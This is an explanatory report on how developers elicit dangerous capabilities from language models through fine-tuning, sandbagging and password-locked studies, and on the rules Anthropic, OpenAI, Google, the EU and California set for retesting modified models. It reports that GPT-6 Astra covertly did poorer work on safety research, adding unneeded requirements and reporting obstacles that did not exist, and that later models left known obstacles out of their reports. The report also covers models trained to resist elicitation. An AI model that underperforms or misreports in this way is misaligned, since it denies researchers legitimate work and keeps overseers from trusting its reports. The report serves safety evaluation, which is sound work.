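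OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, so an attacker might gain by putting that material back. To look for signs of this, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. With refusals removed from both models, they did about equally well on biology tests. This suggests that the reduction had not weakened gpt-oss much and that restoring the data would bring no quick gain, though nobody tested this by restoring it.

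The comparison with o3 also has a weakness, because a result below o3's is reassuring only if OpenAI was right that o3 was below High, and OpenAI based that judgment on tests too. The judgment was more open to question in biology, where OpenAI had already begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025.

The comparison with open rivals has the opposite bias and may overstate the small added risk that the researchers found. They compared gpt-oss at its worst with rivals they hadn't fine-tuned, which might have become more dangerous after similar training. However, they warned that a developer shouldn't consider only the added risk, since a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach High or Critical.

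Better data can produce a larger gain. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training a weaker open model on data from a stronger model closed about 40% of the gap between the two in hazardous chemistry.

### Can fine-tuning recover an ability that is certainly there?

When fine-tuning doesn't raise a score, testers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the training failed to bring it out. They can check the method by hiding a known ability in a model and seeing whether someone who doesn't know how it was hidden can recover it.

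Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models of about seven billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then used fine-tuning to try to recover the good answers without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the ability came back.

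For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the locked ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because the model learns less from the letter of the right answer than from a full solution. Examples from one field of mathematics also unlocked the others, and examples of mathematics could unlock code. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

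The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own real ability, and more examples didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, and that their own result weakens conclusions from such a test. The same problem will arise with any model that is better than the people or models available to write its examples.

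If testers have no good examples but can recognize a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model's usual answers were so poor that almost none were correct, because that left hardly anything to reward.

That may also limit how far the gpt-oss results apply to newer models. A model that completes a third of its attacks has many more successes to learn from than one that almost never completes an attack. Training in hacking could therefore improve a strong model more than it improved gpt-oss, though the gpt-oss results can't show whether it does.

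Password-locked models are an artificial case. The researchers had taught the models the ability shortly before hiding it, so it may have been unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The experiments also measured only how well fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability, not how much new skill it could add.

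In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals and fine-tuning on correct answers. They found that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

Newer work complicates that ranking. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues told four larger open models to give wrong answers and then tried to get the right ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP, the four-option multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, where guessing would score about 25%. The last column gives the average of five training runs and their spread.

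| Model | Told to underperform | With five examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.8 | 19.9 | 58.6 ± 7.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3 | 63.8 | 54.8 ± 14.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8 | 48.3 | 57.3 ± 2.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5 | 22.4 | 57.9 ± 13.2 |

Fine-tuning worked far better than putting examples in the prompt for Mistral and Llama, somewhat better for GPT-OSS, and worse for Qwen. For Llama, the researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

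They also tested Mistral models with abilities hidden by training. Five examples in the prompt raised one password-locked version to 51%, while full fine-tuning reached only 18%. Fine-tuning worked better on a version locked by another method, called circuit breaking, reaching 58% compared with 27% for examples in the prompt.

This does not necessarily contradict the 2024 result, because the two studies used different tests. Niyigaba and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and had at most 400 examples to draw on, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of examples for that type of question. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) also note in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that older password-locked models were easy to unlock by either prompting or training.

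For a tester, the spread between runs may be the more important finding. Qwen averaged 54.8% after fine-tuning, but with a spread of 14.5 points, a single run could easily have scored near 40%. A developer that trained only one test version and reported its score might underestimate the model's ability by more than its safety margin. A test result is a lower bound on ability, so it is sensible to try both prompting and training, repeat the training several times, and keep the best score.

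Niyigaba and colleagues got steadier results by training only a small number of adjustments to parts of the model that behaved differently when it was underperforming. On Qwen, this gave 63.6%, with a spread of about one point. But to use their method, the tester must compare the model's honest and dishonest behavior, and a model that underperforms without being told to may never behave honestly on request.

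### Poor work without a refusal

The models in all of these experiments were instructed or trained to do badly. OpenAI has since found a commercial model doing worse work on some tasks without being instructed to and without notifying the user.

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it abandoned solutions that worked, added unnecessary requirements and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, until the team switched to a different model. OpenAI published its investigation on November 4, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes it at length.

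OpenAI measured the problem with pairs of programming tasks whose code was technically the same, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the investigation. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, which made one version look like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did equally well on both.

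Open refusals explain little of this gap. When OpenAI left them out, the gap fell from 6 points to 5. When OpenAI also removed every case in which Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to hold back help, the gap fell to 4.7 points. It fell to 0.75 points only after OpenAI also removed every case in which the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt.

OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious about work that resembled something harmful, such as training a model to evade monitoring. Telling it to be careful increased the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence in the model's reasoning that it was hiding its abilities to influence decisions about its release, although it couldn't rule out motives that the model didn't write down. The gap had grown from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One of the automatic graders in that training tended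 to score responses that quietly gave less help higher than both open refusal and full compliance, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this was the cause.

For a capability test, why a model underperforms matters less than how many points it loses. Testers who rely on prompting usually look for refusals and correct the score for them, but this correction misses underperformance that doesn't involve a refusal. A model could meet OpenAI's requirement of negligible refusals on a dangerous-capability test and still do only part of what it can do.

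The size of the gap on programming tasks can't be applied to biology or hacking, for which OpenAI has not published the same comparison. But the mechanism is worrying there, because questions about dangerous viruses seem at least as likely to raise ethical doubts as safety research does. If a model scored 40% below its ability on such a test, roughly as Astra did on the safety tasks, it would score about 42 when it could have scored 70.

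A helpful-only model is only a partial answer, because training that rewards a model just for complying may let it comply without using its full ability. The reward should also depend on the quality of the work. One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that changing the weights can help. Researchers subtracted the weight changes associated with one training dataset from Astra. Its work on the safety tasks improved and the gap disappeared, so Astra had been capable of better work. OpenAI doesn't use this procedure in ordinary training and couldn't conclude from the result that the dataset had caused the gap.

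Testers can also repeat OpenAI's comparison by giving the model a dangerous task and a harmless one that needs the same skills. A large difference in scores would suggest that the model wasn't trying its hardest. A model's own account of its work is a poor substitute for this comparison. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting their work.

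Fine-tuning would be less reliable if a model were underperforming on purpose. Jang and colleagues showed that models can resist reinforcement learning meant to reveal an ability, although training on good examples quickly recovered the ability.

### When fine-tuning misleads the tester

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse, or make it look better without improving it. The gpt-oss researchers had to adjust their settings to preserve the model's general ability while they removed its refusals, and a careless team might have damaged that ability.

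Fine-tuning commonly damages a model by teaching it the format of its training examples too well. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small open models on harmless tasks, including multiple-choice science questions and yes-or-no questions. They then gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests. Some of the models trained on short answers gave nonsensical replies of a single letter or word.

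The automatic judge, a model called Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless replies as harmful, so a model that could no longer answer properly appeared to have become dangerous. In a capability test, the same damage would make a model look less capable than it is. For example, a model trained on multiple-choice virology questions might answer "B" when asked to explain how to repair a failed experiment, and the grader would record that it had no knowledge of virology.

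Training longer usually made the models better at the task they were practicing, so a tester who picks the version with the highest practice score can end up with one that fails at everything else. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring ability and coherence together with safety. When training a model on hacking, Wallace and colleagues decided when to stop by checking its results on separate challenges it had not practiced. They didn't report the trained model's scores on the high-school and college challenges because it had seen them in training.

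Grading methods can also give too much credit. Kaunismaa and colleagues examined a method that scores a chemistry answer by counting the technical terms it contains. They used a model to insert realistic mistakes into good answers, such as a wrong temperature or solvent, and the keyword method lowered the score for only 10.5% of these mistakes. A method that compared each part of an answer with a reference answer caught 50.9%.

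Published procedures for harmless chemicals, which experts had checked, contained about 40% of the expected terms, no more than the answers of a fairly weak open model. Answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained 82%. Fine-tuning could easily teach a model to write longer answers with more of the expected terms, and a keyword grader would count this as a gain in dangerous ability.

The comparison method matched human experts' choice of the better of two answers 88% of the time. The keyword method matched it 75% of the time, barely more than the 72% that Kaunismaa and colleagues got by always choosing the longer answer.

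## When a modified model must be tested again

Developers usually keep changing a model after judging its capabilities. They train it further, compress it and build specialized versions of it. Customers may pay to have it retrained on their own data, and anyone who downloads or steals the weights can change them freely. Eventually the original judgment no longer applies to the model people are using.

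Deciding when that has happened is now mostly a matter of judgment. Anthropic, Google and, in its 2023 beta, OpenAI once specified how much progress would call for new tests, but none does now. All three also say more about versions they make themselves than about derivatives that others make.

### The developer's own versions

| Framework | What calls for new tests or analysis | Interval |
|---|---|---|
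| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Test gains equal to a fourfold increase in effective compute | Six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A public model "significantly more capable" than all those already analyzed | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address | None |
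| Google, version 1.0 (replaced) | A sixfold increase in effective compute | Three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Google, version 3.1 | A material gain in capability that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | None |

Under version 2.2, Anthropic first did a quick check that compared each model, new or existing, with the last one that had gone through its full set of tests. It repeated the full set if the model was "notably more capable", meaning that it met either of the two triggers in the table. If a model met neither, Anthropic didn't have to test it further, although its Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a full assessment.

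Anthropic needed the six-month trigger because effective compute is a poor measure of fine-tuning. It planned to track effective compute during pretraining, before most fine-tuning takes place, and had no metric for what improvements in fine-tuning and prompting added later, so it used elapsed time. The trigger also covered models whose weights hadn't changed, since people might have found better ways to use them.

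Small updates counted toward the fourfold trigger because Anthropic always compared a model with the last one it had fully tested. If each update multiplied the total by 1.3, the sixth would bring it to 1.3^6 ≈ 4.8 and require new tests.

Fine-tuning could still improve a model substantially without meeting either trigger. Suppose that five months after a full assessment, Anthropic had a model with 3.5 times the effective compute of the assessed model, measured in pretraining, and had also found a fine-tuning method with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Most of the techniques in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues had larger gains. On the tests that the method improved, the new model would perform as if it had about 17 times the effective compute of the assessed model, yet it would meet neither trigger. Anthropic would notice the improvement only if it ran its automated tests on the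 fine-tuned model.

Once a model met a trigger, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. If the model turned out to be just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were ready.

Google DeepMind's first framework had a similar schedule. Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, with a safety margin to cover the time between rounds of testing. It expected to put the framework into practice by early 2025.

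In version 3.4, Anthropic has a schedule for reports instead of its old schedule for tests. Each Risk Report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analyzed in public. If it finds that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

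Anthropic doesn't define "significantly". It must include capability evaluations and their results in each report, but it doesn't promise to rerun the evaluations. An older model could therefore appear in two reports with the same scores, even if elicitation had improved in the meantime.

The comparison with *all* analyzed models matters for specialized derivatives. If Anthropic fine-tuned an older, smaller model on virology, the result might be much better at virology than the original but weaker overall than Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic doesn't specify whether "more capable" means in general or in the dangerous subject, so it's unclear whether the fine-tuned model would require a separate analysis.

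Anthropic also expects to analyze similar models together, as long as it justifies the grouping. Grouping makes sense for two configurations of the same weights, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Grouping a general model with a version that had extra training in biology would be harder to justify, because Anthropic would have to explain why the training made no difference to the risk.

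Google's procedure is the most detailed of the current three. It treats all versions as one model if they get their basic abilities mainly from the same foundational training run, and it fully assesses that model before its first external release. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google also believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

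Google looks for such gains after it completes a post-training run, which includes fine-tuning. It considers the new version's origin, size, performance on general benchmarks and the kinds of input it handles. If these suggest a meaningful change, Google may run lighter versions of its early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds. As under Anthropic's old rule, it compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains across successive versions are counted together.

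Google's reliance on general benchmarks is the weak point. Fine-tuning on laboratory problems could substantially raise a model's biology scores without changing its results in mathematics and general knowledge. Google's reviewers might still notice the problem when they consider the version's origin, if that includes the contents of its training data. But they don't have to run a biology test to check, because the lighter evaluations are optional.

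OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks it hasn't already addressed with safeguards. Its examples include every frontier model it plans to release, as well as incremental updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. (A distilled model learns from the answers of another model, usually a larger one.)

OpenAI adds in a footnote that if it distills, fine-tunes or quantizes a model it has found to be below High, the new model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

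The footnote treats quantization, distillation and fine-tuning alike, but they are quite different procedures. Quantizing a model means storing its weights with less precision so that it costs less to run, which tends to make it slightly worse. A distilled model is usually weaker than the one it learned from. Developers often fine-tune a model to make it better at something, so fine-tuning is more likely to produce a significant gain.

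The exception for significant gains works only if OpenAI notices them. Its ordinary product tests would probably show a broad improvement. But OpenAI could miss an improvement confined to virology unless it ran the virology tests, which the footnote gives it no reason to do. OpenAI also doesn't specify which earlier model it will compare against. If it compared each version with the one just before it, a series of small gains might never look significant. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

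The footnote now matters less for OpenAI's largest models, because it applies only to derivatives of models below High. GPT-6 Astra is below High only in AI self-improvement, but the footnote could still matter a lot there if OpenAI applies it to each category separately. A version of Astra that researchers fine-tuned on OpenAI's own code would then ordinarily need no further safety measures. OpenAI limits this gap by also applying the framework to agents it uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability.

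OpenAI assesses some specialized models separately. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers in November 2026 and rated it Critical, one level above its rating for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The new model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Astra was already rated Critical, so a lower rating for a model built to find and exploit security flaws would have been surprising. A separate rating would be more informative for a specialized version of a model that was still below the Critical threshold.

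OpenAI promised in August 2026 to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which may change these rules. Axios reported that the company was also introducing stronger safeguards for when it scales up post-training. Those safeguards protect against accidents and theft while a model is still changing, but OpenAI would still need a rule for deciding when the changed model must be assessed again.

### Derivatives that other people make

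A developer can test its own new version before releasing it, but it usually can't test versions that customers, downloaders or thieves make later. It therefore has to account for those versions when it tests the original.

Anthropic did this most explicitly, in a footnote to version 2.2. It said that it included "headroom" in case a model reached a threshold in the months after testing because somebody modified it through one of Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or stole it and used it to create a more dangerous model.

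In the notation used for Google's warning line, the tested score L(m) and the missed ability u must stay below the threshold score θ. Let d be the most that a customer or thief could add by retraining the model. The model has enough headroom if

L(m) + u + d < θ.

Anthropic gave no figure for d and said estimating such effects was "very difficult given the state of research". Its elicitation rule gave no figure either, since it only required testers to consider what an attacker could gain from fine-tuning.

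The headroom covered only widely accessible techniques, so it would not have covered a state weapons program that trained stolen weights on its own secret laboratory results. It also accounted for only the months after testing, although a thief can keep the weights for years and retrain them whenever a better method appears.

Once a model had reached a threshold, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to attack its own safeguards and show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help from the model consistently. Anthropic warned that this might be difficult or impossible if it released the weights or gave untrusted users unmoderated access to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning would probably make the safeguards easy to remove. The requirement would therefore make it hard for Anthropic to sell unrestricted fine-tuning of such a model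 to the general public.

Version 3.4 has no headroom footnote and doesn't mention fine-tuning products. The same dangers now appear only in Anthropic's nonbinding recommendations for the industry. At the threshold for automated research, the recommendations also mention the possibility of employees modifying a model without permission.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, an existing model may need a new assessment when access to it changes, for example when OpenAI enables fine-tuning or releases the weights. Such a change brings the model back under the framework if the earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards is "no longer reasonably applicable". A report that assumed people could only send prompts would be hard to apply to a model whose weights anyone can retrain.

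Testing before release suits open-weight models, because OpenAI can't recall the weights afterward. Releasing weights changes who has access to the model, and OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release is an example of the kind of test this change calls for. OpenAI has no matching rule for theft, which also changes who has access, but at a time the company doesn't choose and may not know about.

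Once OpenAI has allowed fine-tuning or released the weights, its framework doesn't call for testing each new derivative that others make. The footnote on distilled, fine-tuned and quantized models concerns those that "we" make, so it neither exempts other people's derivatives from testing nor provides for testing them.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework has no rule for retesting a model that somebody outside the company modifies. Google tries to account for such models in the original tests by considering the systems people will probably build with the model. It also monitors models after release and may update its assessment of a model's remaining risk if something goes wrong. When people run a model's weights on their own computers, Google would have to learn about dangerous derivatives from public reports or incidents.

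Google's first framework covered the origins of models in more detail. It described safeguards that Google might apply to "models and their descendants", and one of its security levels called for an unforgeable record of each model's lineage. With such a record, a company can identify the internal versions that depend on a verdict that turned out to be wrong, but the record would not help with models outside the company's control.

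Someone can also make a derivative of a closed model without using its weights, by training another model on its answers to many questions (distillation). CNA reported that OpenAI was seeing more attempts to misuse its AI, including by groups trying to distill its models. None of the retesting rules applies to the resulting model, because the original developer neither makes nor authorizes it.

Anthropic once required protection against this kind of copying even at its lower security standard, ASL-2. It dropped the requirement in October 2024, explaining that models under that standard had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds. That reasoning holds only if the capability assessment is correct and the copied answers don't help someone else build a model that reaches a threshold.

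### An example: a new fine-tuning service

Suppose a developer tests a closed model on biology, with refusals removed and good tools, and it scores 54, below the threshold of 70. Two months later, the developer opens a service that trains private copies of the model on examples customers upload. A vaccine company uploads several thousand solved laboratory problems, and its copy would score 72 if anyone tested it.

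Under Anthropic's version 2.2, opening the service wouldn't have triggered a new full assessment, because the original model's weights hadn't changed and only two months had passed. But Anthropic should already have allowed for its own fine-tuning products in its original verdict. The headroom in this example was 16 points (70 − 54), and the customer's training added 18, so the allowance was too small. The developer might not learn this until its next full round of tests, if then, because nobody has to test the customers' copies.

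Under version 3.4, Anthropic wouldn't have to publish a separate analysis just for opening the service, since it hasn't released a more capable model. A private copy for one company probably isn't a public release either. Anthropic's next Risk Report, due at most six months after the last, would cover the original model. Anthropic must use that report to discuss noteworthy changes to the safeguards it described before. If the last report's conclusions depended on customers being unable to retrain the model, the new service is clearly such a change. Anthropic has also promised to try hard to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase risk, so it would have reason to examine the service before opening it. It could choose how to do so, including whether to fine-tune anything.

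OpenAI's framework covers this case most directly because it explicitly mentions enabling fine-tuning. The developer ran its earlier tests on the assumption that nobody outside the company could retrain the model, so it should conclude that its capability report no longer applies. It would then have to match its tests to the new level of access. Testers should act like an ambitious customer, training copies of the model on the best biology data that the service would accept and keeping the highest score. If that score reached 72, OpenAI would have to apply the safeguards for the threshold or restrict the service so that customers couldn't reach that score, for example by limiting the training data.

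Even here, the developer could argue that the old report still applied because its filters would block dangerous training data. That would be reasonable if it had tested the filters with data like the vaccine company's, which is legitimate and might look harmless. The developer could also regard the private copies as models it had fine-tuned itself, since they are trained on its own servers. The presumption against additional safety measures would then apply to them too. The footnote's wording doesn't rule out this interpretation, although the customer chooses the data.

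The outcome under Google's framework depends on what counts as a new version. Opening the service doesn't change the original model, so there is no capability gain to assess. But the vaccine company's copy gets its basic abilities from the same foundational training run, so by Google's definition it is a version of the same model, and it has just been through a post-training run. On a literal reading, Google should consider whether the copy has improved enough to need a full assessment. An 18-point improvement that crosses the threshold would satisfy both parts of the test.

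Google could avoid this in two ways. It promises to check "various" versions after post-training, which leaves it free to choose which ones. It may also skip the full assessment for a small, private release if its reviewers accept the remaining risk. A copy that only one customer can use might qualify, and each copy would still be a small release even if the whole service had ten thousand customers.

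### The European code and California's law

The European Union's code of practice and California's Senate Bill 53 both deal with modified models, but only the code sets a standard for elicitation. The Future of Life Institute used that standard in its comparison. Senate Bill 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to explain how they set and assess capability thresholds. It doesn't require them to remove refusals or fine-tune a model for the tests.

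Under the code, a company gives regulators a report on each covered model and its risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet both sets of rules, says the company will carry out a new risk assessment and update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The first example it gives of such grounds is a material change in capability through further post-training, which is close to the second part of Google's test.

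For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report. It won't update it if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. The six-month check is a useful addition to the Preparedness Framework, which sets no interval. But checking whether the *model* has changed could miss new ways to fine-tune it, which Anthropic's old six-month trigger was meant to catch.

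OpenAI says it may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. Such tests could reveal gains significant enough to be an exception to its footnote on derivatives. For a fine-tuned model, the tests would need to cover the subject of the fine-tuning.

Europe also has a rule for people who modify somebody else's model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company generally takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If that computation cost $100 million, the limit would be about $33 million. Fine-tuning usually costs far less, so almost no customer or downloader would reach the limit, and the vaccine company in the example certainly wouldn't.

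California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations of computation, and fine-tuning counts toward that total. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law leaves it to large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

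The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies OpenAI's test of material change to models covered by the EU's AI Act, but sets no separate test of substantial modification for California. It also omits the Preparedness Framework's clause about enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights, which is OpenAI's clearest promise about fine-tuning services. That promise may be harder to enforce as a result, because the *Frontier Governance Framework* is the one OpenAI must follow under California's law.

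## Whether a verdict on the original model covers its fine-tuned derivatives

If a developer finds that a model is below a capability threshold, the finding can also hold for models that other people fine-tune from it, because fine-tuning the original in the same way would produce the same capabilities. The finding carries over if the developer's testers fine-tuned the original about as much as those people did, or if the original scored so far below the threshold that the difference in fine-tuning wouldn't change the finding.

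This reasoning applies only to what a model can do. It fails when a developer releases a dangerous model because its safeguards seem adequate, and it doesn't show how a derivative will behave.

### The condition for coverage

Write A(M, b) for the best result that anyone can get from model M with a budget b of computation, data and skill. Suppose that somebody spends d on making a derivative D, and a user then spends e on prompts, tools or further training. (Both letters now stand for budgets.) Then

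A(D, e) ≤ A(M, d + e).

Anyone with the original model M and both budgets could make the fine-tuned derivative D and then use it, so people can already get from M whatever D can do. The plus sign means having both sets of resources, since data and skill don't add up the way money does.

A below-threshold verdict covers D if A(M, d + e) is below the threshold score θ. Nobody can measure A directly. The testers have only their own best score L, which they reached with a budget t, so they have to estimate how far L falls short:

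shortfall = A(M, d + e) − L = [A(M, t) − L] + [A(M, d + e) − A(M, t)].

The first bracket is ability that the testers missed despite having the resources to find it. The second is what a larger budget would add. It is zero or negative if the people who make and use the derivative have no more of any resource than the testers had. The verdict covers the derivative if the shortfall is smaller than the safety margin, θ − L.

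Fine-tuning budgets can be hard to compare. A university laboratory may have far less computation than the developer but much better experimental data, so it might still draw more capability from the model. Testers can allow for this by assuming a generous amount of each resource separately.

The budget also needs a limit. With unlimited resources, someone could discard M's weights and train a better model, so A(M, b) would eventually pass any threshold, however weak M was. OpenAI set a limit for its gpt-oss tests by assuming an attacker who could train the model a good deal further but couldn't have built it from scratch.

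Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines elicitation similarly, as looking for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation. A low score then supports an "inability safety case", an argument that the model is safe because it can't do the harm. Google DeepMind acknowledges that testers can always improve a score a little more, so there is no clear stopping point. It thinks that trying to outdo every likely attacker is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. This position is more reasonable for a closed model, which the developer can test again or withdraw, than for open weights, which people may go on improving for years.

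### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer gives a model a biology test with a threshold of 60. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests scores 35. After the testers train that version on solved biology problems, it scores 42, which leaves a safety margin of 18 points.

A law firm then fine-tunes the model for an afternoon on 2,000 contracts. The firm uses less of every resource than the testers did, and its data contain no biology. Its staff can write good prompts, but so could the testers. The second bracket is therefore zero or negative, and the verdict fails only if the testers' result was at least 18 points below what they could have achieved with their own resources. The firm's training may have weakened the model's refusals, but this doesn't change the conclusion, because the testers started from a version without refusals.

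If a biology company gives the model ten times as much biology training as the testers did, the testers have no score for that amount and have to extrapolate. They can do so if they saved a copy of the model after a tenth of their own training run.

Suppose the copy scored 35 before training, 40 after the first tenth of the training, and 42 at the end. If another tenfold increase in training adds 2 more points, the company's model will score 44. If it instead multiplies the total gain by the same factor as before (7 ÷ 5 = 1.4), the model will score about 45. Either way, the verdict covers the company's model with about 15 points to spare.

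Now suppose the copy scored 37, so the first tenth of the fine-tuning added 2 points and the rest added 5. Another 5 points would bring the score to 47, well below the threshold. But if the total gain of 7 points were multiplied by 3.5 again, the score would be 35 + 24.5 = 59.5, close enough to the threshold that an ordinary measurement error could lead testers to miss that the model had crossed it. The testers can't say that the verdict covers this derivative without training the model further themselves.

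The final score is 42 in both cases. A developer that publishes only that score doesn't give outsiders the information they need to judge heavily trained derivatives. One training run isn't enough either, since Niyigaba and colleagues found a spread of 14.5 points between runs on the same model.

### Where the estimate can fail

The inequality always holds, but testers can badly underestimate A(M, d + e).

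Tests of the original model may have missed ability that was already in it. This is a particular danger if the developer has tried to delete hazardous knowledge from the weights. According to Google DeepMind, the ideal method would make that knowledge as hard to restore as to teach to a model that never had it. Researchers dispute whether any current method removes knowledge from the weights. If a method only makes the knowledge hard to reach, a derivative could recover much of it with little fine-tuning. Testers should therefore try to restore the knowledge before they trust a low score.

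The conclusion about the law firm is also weaker if the original model has hidden abilities. In the password-lock experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, training on mathematics could unlock a hidden ability to write code. If the original model had a hidden ability in biology, training on another subject might conceivably unlock some of it.

The second danger is training data from a stronger model, the teacher. Kaunismaa and colleagues used such data to close about 40% of the gap between a weak and a strong model in hazardous chemistry. If the same fraction applied to the invented example, a teacher that scored 80 would raise the model from 35 to 53, and one that scored 100 would raise it to 61, past the threshold. The derivative's maker might spend very little, because someone else has already paid to train the teacher.

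The best possible derivative of an old model may improve whenever a better model comes out, because the better model can write training examples for the old one. Testers can't use a model that doesn't exist yet, but a developer with a stronger unreleased model could use it to write examples for the test. That would give some idea of what outsiders will be able to do a few months later.

Better methods have a similar effect. Google DeepMind cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times without a new model, by letting models use tools and reason step by step, among other techniques. Davidson and colleagues add that such improvements are difficult to govern because many different people can develop them. A(M, b) therefore rises over time even when M and b stay the same, so a verdict should include the date until which the developer expects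 it to hold.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. This is sensible, but a fixed margin runs out as methods improve. If methods added 6 points a year in the invented example, the 18-point margin would last at most three years, even if nobody trained the model more heavily than the testers had.

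#### Merging with other models

People can also make a derivative by merging, which combines the weights of several models without further training. Merging is common and takes little compute. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), independent contributors often fine-tune the same model on different data and then combine the results.

A merged model is a derivative of each of its parents. The formula still applies if d includes the other parent's weights, but the testers probably didn't have those weights. If the other parent is already above the threshold, the merged model may be too, although an attacker who has the dangerous parent could use it directly. It would be more worrying if two models below the threshold produced one above it. A merged model can be better than either parent. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes a merge of two DeepSeek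 models, one for mathematics and one for programming, that beat both of them on reasoning tests.

Merging seems to be a weak way to create abilities that neither parent has. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied models that read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One had learned to classify this activity, a second to answer questions about the other model's instructions, and a third to do both tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà then asked the models to extract a secret word that the other model was hiding, a task none of them had practiced.

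The model trained on both tasks found the word 23.7% of the time, while neither specialist exceeded 9.5%. Different ways of merging the specialists gave rates between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best weighted combination of the specialists' weight changes captured only 37% of the jointly trained model's changes in one model family and 30% in another.

These experiments used small LoRA additions to models of eight or nine billion parameters, so merges of whole models might do better. The results are mildly reassuring about merging but less so about joint training, because a tester who trains one copy of a model on virology and another on laboratory software may miss what a single copy could do after learning both.

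#### Subjects nobody tested

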